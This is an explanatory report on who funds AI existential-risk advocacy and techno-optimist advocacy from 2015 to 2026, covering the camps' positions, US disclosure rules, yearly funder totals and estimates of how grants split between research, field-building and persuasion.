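# Funding and Public Visibility of AI Existential-Risk Advocacy and AI Techno-Optimist Advocacy, 2015 to 2026

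## The two camps and the kinds of money involved

Since about 2015, two loose groups have competed to shape how the public and governments see advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI-risk advocates warn that it could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects, which they call existential risk, and they want governments to restrain it. Techno-optimist advocates hold that fast AI progress is about the best thing that could happen to humanity and that regulation is the main danger. Foundations, wealthy technologists, venture capital firms and AI companies fund this advocacy, and each side accuses the other of buying its influence. These accusations are hard to check because some people belong to both camps, and because US law requires exact dates and amounts to be disclosed for some kinds of spending but lets others go unreported.

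### What each side says it wants

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune (2023) named Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, first among its signatories. The statement proposes no policy, and members of the camp want different ones. Earlier that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught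 theorist who has warned of extinction for two decades, wants a treaty that would halt the research, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Many others would settle for binding rules on the leading companies.

The alignment problem underlies all of these. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system much more capable than people will pursue aims that people would accept. AI-risk advocates think companies are improving capability faster than researchers are improving control, so they want to slow capability development and speed up research on control.

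Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known voice on the other side. According to the firm's summary of his views in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he believes that the free market should decide the future of AI and that AI may save the world. In his Techno-Optimist Manifesto a few months later, Andreessen called impeding AI "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. His reasoning was that delaying AI lets people die whom earlier cures would have saved.

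Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, supports a similar policy for more unusual reasons. Its founders argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this. They say regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to steer and suppress the variety that lets it adapt, so the market should find the uses of a new technology. They also expect intelligence to move beyond biological life. The political demand is for a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws on AI, which lawyers call preemption.

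The two sides disagree about how likely catastrophe is and whether governments could do anything useful about it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the e/acc pseudonym "Beff Jezos", puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero". But an accelerationist could accept that the risk is real and still oppose regulation. Many accelerationists favour releasing advanced systems openly, so that a large number of good AIs can check a dangerous one. AI-risk advocates reply that this assumes the good AIs can be controlled, which is the point in dispute.

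### Labels, and who applies them

"Doomer" is used mostly by opponents. TechTarget found it more common as a pejorative than as a self-description, and one interviewee had never heard anyone in AI safety apply it to themselves. Many people labeled doomers would rather say that they advocate AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Fortune (2025) described Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as profoundly angry at being called one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, warns that the label turns a belief someone holds on present evidence into an identity, which is harder to revise.

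Members of e/acc chose the label "accelerationist", but journalists also apply it to investors and executives who never endorsed the movement's ideas about thermodynamics. Andreessen himself uses "techno-optimist". Accelerationists insult their opponents by calling them "decels", short for decelerationists.

The third label, "techno-utopian", comes from critics of both camps and does not distinguish between them. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* applies it to both e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that directs giving by estimated impact and supplies much of the funding for AI-risk work. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes a family dispute between people who share a vision of minds spreading through space and differ mainly over how dangerous the next step is. That seems right about the philosophers in each camp, but it fits less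 well for a venture capitalist worried about compliance costs or a computer scientist worried about the next ten years.

### Where the line blurs

Amodei, the standard example, left OpenAI because he thought it took the technology's dangers too lightly, and he now runs one of its main rivals. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP report, places him among the doomers and notes that critics call his stance hypocritical. He also sees harm in delay. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the entrepreneur John Collison asked whether slowing AI might be the bigger risk, and Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

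Many people on the AI-risk side also expect great things from AI. The superintelligence statement opens with an acknowledgment that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Many of the movement's donors and thinkers are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The future they hope for includes a safe superintelligence, and they fear losing its benefits as well as everyone's lives.

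Some prominent backers of AI-risk advocacy have also funded or founded AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder, helped to found the Future of Life Institute, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk signed its pause letter four months before announcing his own AI company, xAI. The philosopher Émile Torres concluded from such cases, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, that the doomers have done more to speed up AI than the accelerationists have. The links are well documented, but the further suggestion that there would probably be no race without the doomers is a guess that cannot be tested. Torres also reports the builders' usual defence that somebody will build the technology anyway, so cautious people should build it first.

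These donors funded both warnings about AI and AI companies. Donors who fund AI-risk advocacy and techno-optimist advocacy at the same time are much harder to find. Peter Thiel comes fairly close, though his ties to the two sides are years apart. He cofounded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky in 2006, and AFP now describes the leading accelerationists as aligned with him. People within the same company back opposing sides more visibly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, finances election groups on the techno-optimist side, while *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists OpenAI employees among the backers of a group allied with the AI-risk side.

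### The people who belong to neither

A third group, usually called AI ethics, campaigns against harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and policing software, surveillance, disinformation, and low pay for the workers who label data. The 2023 pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by some of the group's leading researchers, who promptly disowned the campaign. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations deploying the systems. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people do not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

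Unlike the techno-optimists, this group wants regulation, but it disagrees with the AI-risk camp about what regulation is for. The fullest recent version of its case comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that optimists and pessimists alike treat superhuman AI as inevitable, when it should be one policy outcome among several.

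They also object to the way longtermists multiply the probability of extinction by the value of everything it would prevent. If that value includes endless future generations, even a 1% probability outweighs any present injustice, and the 1% itself comes from polling experts about an event with no precedent. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it has less force against someone who expects a catastrophe within a few decades. Such a catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and one can care about them without counting future generations.

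Loi and colleagues add that existential risk is convenient for AI companies because it threatens no current business model. In their account, profits continue if the technology stays controllable and stop mattering if it does not. That may explain why some executives are happy to talk about extinction, but it does not explain why some advocates demand a ban on the companies' stated goal.

Other observers divide the debate differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who speak of national security and competition with China. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea of two opposing sides. Gage counts six factions, and one of her distinctions matters when adding up spending. A widely used tracker of election spending sorts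 groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", but "pro-safety" includes populists who object to who controls AI. They may vote with the AI-risk camp, but their money does not fund warnings about extinction. According to Gage, the AI ethics faction has no election spending.

### How the money travels, and what the law reveals

In September 2026, a wave of posts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) replied that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the accusation for their own reasons, but conceded that many well-funded groups do promote the message about AI risk. Testing either claim requires knowing which channels the money went through.

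A private foundation is a charity that makes grants, usually with money from one family or company. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends who should receive the money. An equity investor buys part of a company and hopes for a return. Lobbyists are paid to try to influence officials on laws and rules. A 501(c)(4) group, named for a clause of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Corporate communications are whatever a company publishes about itself and its views, from advertisements to podcasts.

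| Channel | What US law makes public | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation grant | Recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, in a yearly tax return | Little, though the return can appear almost two years after the payment |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity's grants above $5,000 | Which donor recommended which grant |
| Equity investment in a private company | Usually a short notice giving the amount raised and the company's directors | The investors and their shares, unless someone announces them |
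| Registered federal lobbying | Quarterly reports with the client, the lobbyists, the issues and total spending | How the total divides among issues; the cost of urging the public to contact Congress |
| 501(c)(4) group | Yearly totals and grants to other organisations; spending on election advertisements | Most donors |
| Super PAC | Donors above $200, with dates and amounts; spending for or against each candidate | Whoever stands behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit or a shell company |
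| Corporate communications | Almost nothing; a listed company publishes its overall costs | What any particular message cost |

Donor disclosure can vary even within one network. Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Its affiliate Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns for the same agenda, has no donor list to consult. Journalists sometimes fill such gaps. For example, Gage cites press reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side.

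Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic candidates, raised $5.5 million and spent $18.7 million, because the lead committee passes money down to it. Adding up every committee's receipts, transfers included, counts the transferred money twice.

The gaps in the public record probably affect the two camps unequally. AI-risk groups rely heavily on foundation grants, which leave a record for each recipient. A venture capital firm can publish its cofounder's 7,000-word essay on its website and record a podcast about it without filing anything. A comparison based only on public filings would tend to miss more of this kind of advocacy than of grant-funded work, though donor-advised funds also hide the identities of donors on the AI-risk side.

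### Money promised and money paid

A commitment is money a donor has promised, perhaps over several years, and a disbursement is money the donor has paid out. The difference matters if, for example, a foundation promises an advocacy group $3 million in 2024, to be paid at $1 million a year from 2024 to 2026, while a rival group spends $1.5 million every year. The first group's 2024 funding exceeds its rival's spending only if the whole commitment is counted in that year.

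| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, by commitment | $3m | $0 | $0 | $3m |
| Foundation, by disbursement | $1m | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| Rival group's spending | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $4.5m |

If grants are counted when they are committed, the foundation appears to give twice as much as its rival in 2024 and nothing afterward, but if they are counted when they are paid, it gives less than the rival every year. Someone who added the 2024 promise from a press release to the later instalments from tax returns would count those instalments twice and reach a false total of $5 million. Foundation tax returns list grants paid separately from grants approved for future payment, so this error can be avoided when using them. It is harder to avoid with recipients' accounts, because US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional promise as income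 in the year it receives the promise.

### Three separate counts

This report counts research money, persuasion money and money for building AI separately, and sorts each payment by what it buys, regardless of what the donor hoped it would lead to. Research money pays for studying AI systems and how to control them. Persuasion money pays for changing what the public or officials think and do, through campaigns, media, lobbying and elections. Building money pays for chips, data centres and the staff who make the systems.

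Published accounts often mix these kinds of money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, as evidence that a narrative about superintelligence attracts resources, but by their own description the money went to safety research. Torres writes that Tallinn "donated" $25 million to Anthropic as part of its first funding round, but investors in a funding round buy shares. The largest distortion would come from treating investment in AI companies as techno-optimist advocacy. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by the time Torres wrote, far more than any advocacy budget, and the head of OpenAI had signed the extinction statement.

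Some grants are hard to classify. Field-building, which brings people into a field through courses, fellowships and events, can involve training an engineer to study AI systems or placing an adviser in a senator's office. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues call that a direct channel of influence. The fellowship is closer to persuasion than to research, even though a fellow in a Senate office may spend most days explaining the technology to colleagues and never mention extinction.

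## Who has paid for work on AI risk, year by year

Philanthropy pays for much of the work on AI risk outside AI companies and governments, and most of that money comes from a handful of technology fortunes. Few funders report research, field-building and policy work separately, so nearly every annual total combines money for research with money for persuasion.

### The first donors, 2015 to 2021

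In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The institute asked academics for proposals and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that year, according to *Longtermist Funders*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about people and organisations concerned with the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, also gave the institute $1.2 million in August 2015, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

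Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started in 2011. Moskovitz made his money as a cofounder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and the couple aim to give their fortune away within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them.

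In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, explained its interest in AI. Berger (2025) recalls in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that somebody would develop "transformative" AI within 20 years. Karnofsky expected mostly good consequences but thought misuse or a major accident could be catastrophic. Hardly anyone worked on the problem, so Open Philanthropy's early grants went mainly to training programmes and new research centres.

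Jaan Tallinn, the Skype cofounder, has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. Part-time evaluators recommend grants and the donor decides which to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders by a donation platform, lists SFF's annual totals, taken from the fund's website, as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. These totals include grants for work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 2025 recipients by field and assigned 86% of the money, about $29 million, to AI. Some of this money pays for persuasion, since Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

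A third funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, made much smaller grants, often to individuals. It gave just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him a vast supply he hadn't asked for. The gift is usually valued at $665 million, which is the market price multiplied by the number of tokens, but selling so many tokens would drive the price down. One informal estimate puts the gift at somewhat more than $500 million.

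Either figure is more than all other AI-risk donors combined had given in any year up to then. But the institute has given only a small part of the money to others. It announced a $25 million grant programme in 2021, and Manifund counts eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million. The rest can fund the institute's own staff and campaigns, or stay in reserve. Adding $665 million to the field's income for 2021 would therefore show a spike in funding that did not reach researchers or campaigners at the time.

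### The FTX Future Fund

The next big donor was the FTX Future Fund, which lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it with several colleagues in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million across all causes in its first year. According to its published list, the fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August, about as much as SFF gave to all its causes in 2023.

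FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Grantees still waiting for their money never received it, and those who had it could not safely spend it, because the managers of the bankruptcy could demand some payments back for FTX's creditors. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return them.

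Open Philanthropy, the obvious funder to step in, was also short of money. Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 mentions both the funding gaps that the Future Fund left and a 50% fall in Open Philanthropy's available assets, which later recovered. The Future Fund's collapse also complicates any total for 2022, because the fund's old list includes grants that it never paid and grants that recipients gave back.

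### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Open Philanthropy had made more than 310 grants on AI risk by March 2025, worth over $450 million, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. It committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it should have expanded earlier. He blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He thought better AI models had since made safety research more productive, because researchers could now test on real systems what they had previously only theorised about.

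The growth since then has been very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Period | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m |
| 2025 | $351m |
| August 2026 alone | $352m |
| All of 2026 | over $1bn (expected in September) |

So Coefficient promised slightly more in one month than in the whole of the previous year. As late as March 2026, Berger had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time for each dollar spent and produces results later.

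Coefficient Giving made the change because its staff now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and in one case Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

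### The other funders in 2026

Several other funders are also growing quickly, some from nothing. Manifund published these estimates in November 2026. They are meant to cover only AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
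| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pooled fund, mainly for work in Europe and Asia |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | New joint grant round for several donors |
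| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Training organisation that now makes grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | German investor Jan Beckers's fund |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Open donation platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
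| Sum | $566m | $1.85bn | |

The 2025 column is fairly reliable, though it counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. The 2026 column is much less reliable. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. Longview has taken down the web page where it stated its $200 million aim. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Manifund bases its $40 million figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund on private communications, but Trace, Manifund's database of past donations, has an estimate of $25 million for the same year.

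Trace is useful for looking up a particular grant, but its totals should be used with caution. Manifund says that software assigns most of the cause labels and that some entries are Manifund's best guesses about funders who do not report.

A few of these funders also fund work that AI-risk advocates might oppose. Schmidt Sciences gives about $10 million a year to safety research, but Manifund describes Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio as more focused on beneficial uses and on accelerating AI capabilities.

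### Annual estimates, 2017 to 2026

No organisation has counted the field's income every year using the same definition. The table lists the available estimates, and its last column is as important as its second.

| Year | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m | Centre for Effective Altruism | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | about $40m | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Spending on AI safety by the effective altruism movement, from Open Philanthropy's grants database |
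| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2022 | about $32m | FTX Future Fund's published list | One funder's AI safety grants, February to August |
| 2023 | about $77m | Sum of outside counts | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy ($46m), SFF ($30m) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4m), less $3m that passed between them |
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
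| 2024 | $450m to $750m | Derived from Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate | All philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| 2025 | $566m | Sum of Manifund's estimates | Eight funders |
| 2026 | $1.85bn | Sum of Manifund's estimates | Thirteen funders, expected |

The table shows a 200-fold increase in nine years, but some of that comes from broader definitions and better record-keeping. The true increase must still be very large, since Coefficient's commitments alone rose roughly sixfold between 2024 and 2026 under the same definition.

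The second 2024 estimate is derived from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which put climate philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and judged this to be about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million. If that is right, Manifund's total for 2025 is too low. Coefficient committed $183 million more in 2025 than in 2024, so even if all other donors gave the same amount as in 2024, the 2025 total would be $633 million to $933 million. Manifund's list leaves out many individual donors and smaller foundations, which could account for some of the gap. But the estimate is weak evidence for an exact total, because it relies on a rounded multiple from an appeal for new donors.

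### Why counts of Coefficient Giving's money disagree

Estimates of Coefficient's annual giving to AI safety differ by a factor of three or more, even for the same year. An outside count of its public grants database found about $46 million for 2023. *Longtermist Funders* lists about $65 million a year, and Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is $168 million. The organisation grew between 2023 and 2024, but most of the difference comes from what each count includes.

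The totals depend most on which categories are counted. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. The outside count for 2023 was also $46 million, but the match is a coincidence. Subtracting the technical research amounts from the headline figures leaves $122 million in 2024, nearly three-quarters of that year's total, and $194 million in 2025 for security and field-building.

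In 2024 Open Philanthropy ran its field-building under a separate programme for global catastrophic risks, so outsiders who count only its grants labelled AI would miss a good deal of money meant for AI. People also drop labels when they copy figures. *Longtermist Funders* states that the organisation spent about $50 million "on AI safety" in 2024, but Berger gave that figure for technical research only.

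Coefficient's headline series may leave out policy grants, which would make the total for AI risk higher still. Its description lists technical safety, security and field-building but not policy, though Coefficient has a policy team in Washington.

A second source of error is that many grants appear late in the public database or never appear. Berger explained that the database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy did not want credit for their giving. These donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a spreadsheet of grants by effective altruist funders, pointed out that the database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The spreadsheet's compiler then raised the figures.

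The gap is just as clear for 2026. Manifund found $240.6 million of 2026 grants in Coefficient's main AI fund and $46.3 million in a related fund for catastrophic risks. Together that is about $287 million, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The database was missing Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution. Entries also change after publication. The catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million between two of Manifund's checks.

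Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million, even though the database is incomplete, because Manifund added the main AI fund ($324.3 million) to a related fund ($85 million) that supports work on more than AI. Its total therefore probably includes some grants that Coefficient would not call AI safety and omits others that Coefficient would.

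Timing is another problem, because Coefficient reports the money it commits rather than the money spent each year. In 2026 it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If the money is paid out evenly, these commitments of about $138 million will fund about $58 million of work a year.

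Coefficient's own series is the best choice for comparing years because it uses one definition throughout and includes grants missing from the database. It is a poor measure of what grantees spend in a given year, especially 2026, because many of that year's new awards run into 2027 and beyond.

Sources differ on what the $1 billion expected for 2026 covers. Coefficient Giving uses the figure for its technical safety, security and field-building work. Manifund describes it at one point as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post encouraging people to work at Coefficient, puts the AI grants from Good Ventures alone at around $1 billion, with more to come from dozens of other donors. By that count, the total would be more than $1 billion.

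### How much depends on one couple

Moskovitz and Tuna's share depends on which of these numbers is the numerator and which is the denominator. On Manifund's list, Coefficient gave $409 million of $566 million in 2025, or 72%. If nearly all the grants in the public database are Good Ventures' money, as Berger's description of it suggests, the couple's share is also 72%. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. If they also supplied a fifth of its AI money on Manifund's list, the couple's share falls to 58%.

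Coefficient's share is lower when measured against the broader total derived from the climate comparison. Its $351 million would be between 38% and 55% of all philanthropy for AI safety in 2025, and I would put the share at a little over half.

*Longtermist Funders* arrives at a similar figure, about 55%.

The couple's expected share of 2026 funding on Manifund's list is about 56%. This counts $1 billion from Good Ventures, the $29 million that Moskovitz put into SFF's main round, and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants are still mostly planned, raises the share to 65%. The share seems to be falling slightly as new funders arrive, even though the couple's own giving is more than doubling.

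Moskovitz's $29 million made up 46% of SFF's main round, which Tallinn had previously funded alone. The best-known alternative to Coefficient now gets nearly half its money from Coefficient's main donor. SFF's evaluators are different people, though, and can back projects that Coefficient's staff turned down.

One argument for relying on a single large donor is that Good Ventures paid for this work when almost nobody else would, and some small early grants went to projects that became important institutions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for safety research. The programme, now called MATS, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, and Coefficient Giving cites MATS's report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor with a long horizon and specialist staff can make such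 speculative grants repeatedly, and can also commit $160 million to a new organisation without first recruiting other donors.

A single dominant funder can also block bad ideas. When many donors decide independently, a harmful project needs only the most optimistic one to agree to fund it. This is a danger in AI, where research meant to improve safety can also make systems more capable. But it is a reason for donors to consult one another, which half a dozen large funders could do. Relying on one dominant funder gives no protection against that funder's own mistakes.

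Coefficient Giving has itself made much of the case against dependence on its main donor, Good Ventures. It admits that it has blind spots, citing its slow start on technical research, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for such work in the meantime. It also says that Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and may be a poor fit for some conservative groups working on AI policy.

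Policy groups have a further problem, because officials care who funds such groups. A right-of-centre group in Washington gains credibility from right-of-centre donors, and a group in Brussels gains it from European ones. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. A laboratory studying how models deceive their users has less need for varied donors, since its experiments work equally well whoever funds them.

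Coefficient concludes that it can usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. It was recruiting donors when it wrote this, and nobody can measure the cost-effectiveness of preventing an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. It is still plausible that outside donors can find more cost-effective grants, because if one funder avoids certain kinds of work for reasons unrelated to their quality, good projects of those kinds will be underfunded. One evaluator in SFF's 2024 round estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high.

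Dependence also shapes what grantees propose. An adviser to large donors has described attending strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Manifund counts only 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, so $1 billion in a year comes to about $23 million each. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work.

The money could also stop. FTX supplied a much smaller share of the field's income than Good Ventures does now, and its failure still left many grantees in trouble. Good Ventures is far more stable and has operated for more than a decade, but its assets can fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. A crash in AI shares would then shrink the fortunes of the two main donors at the same time. One of the people Chen consulted replied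 that safety funding would matter much less in that case, because dangerous systems would probably be further off.

New donors may reduce the dependence on one couple without reducing this exposure. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of money, potentially $40 billion a year, to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic had listed by late November 2026, according to Chen. Its staff and founders could add many more independent decision-makers to the field, but their wealth would depend on the same industry.

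## What the AI-risk grants pay for

AI-risk grants pay mostly for research and for training researchers. They also support policy institutes, fellowships and government advisers. Public campaigning probably received a tenth of the money or less in 2025.

### Dividing the grants by use

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of AI-risk grant money. Technical research received 45% of its 2025 total, spread over more than 200 grants, and security and field-building received the rest.

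Field-building grants can pay for media projects as well as training. Coefficient's open call for field-building proposals invites both, along with events and coworking spaces. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to cover three years, according to Manifund. BlueDot has itself made almost 1,300 grants, averaging about $7,000, to people working on AI safety and biosecurity.

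*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the online forum LessWrong, sorted $764 million of individual grants up to June 2026 by research direction. Field-building was the largest group, at $326 million, and evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) received $97 million. Governments supplied about $339 million of the total. The field-building figure includes the task force that became Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing laboratory that is very different from the donor-funded influence critics of AI-risk advocacy have in mind.

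The analysis also shows that governance work received $18.4 million in 2023, up from $0.4 million in 2018, while technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. These numbers are incomplete because the analysis itemises only $177 million of Open Philanthropy's grants, well under half of the total Open Philanthropy had given by March 2025. Manifund's Trace database is much larger, with more than 4,500 grants since 2003 totalling $2.8 billion, according to *Announcing Trace*. However, its cause labels are mostly automatic and are no more reliable for dividing the money by cause.

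Headcounts are a useful check. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations with an estimate of how many full-time staff at each work on AI safety. Adding up the categories, and leaving out organisations that have closed, gives this division:

| Kind of work | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 620 | 56% |
| Governance | 223 | 20% |
| Policy research and forecasting | 181 | 16% |
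| Advocacy | 79 | 7% |
| Watchdogs and support for whistleblowers | 6 | 1% |

Some of these people work for AI companies or governments, so grants don't fund them. Excluding them raises advocacy's share to 9%. The list also has errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice, and MATS, a training programme, is counted as technical research. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

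The most important omission is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group founded by a former congressman. It has about 34 employees and an estimated budget of more than $20 million a year, and Coefficient is one of its funders. Including it would raise advocacy's share of the staff outside companies and governments to about 13%.

None of these sources measures the whole field by use, but together they support rough ranges for philanthropic grants in 2025:

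| Use | Estimated share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 35–45% | Coefficient's own figures |
| Field-building and security | 30–45% | Coefficient's total less technical research |
| Policy research | 10–20% | Governance grants in 2023, headcounts |
| Placing staff in government | 1–3% | Size of the early fellowship grants |
| Public campaigning and lobbying | 5–10% | Headcounts, a few known budgets |

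Campaigning and government placements together receive between 6% and 13% of the grant money. One could reasonably add policy research, which is meant to get officials to act, and perhaps a quarter of field-building. Even at the top of every range, the total is about 44%. Most of the money therefore does not pay for persuasion, though the share that does may be a good deal larger than the budgets of campaign groups suggest.

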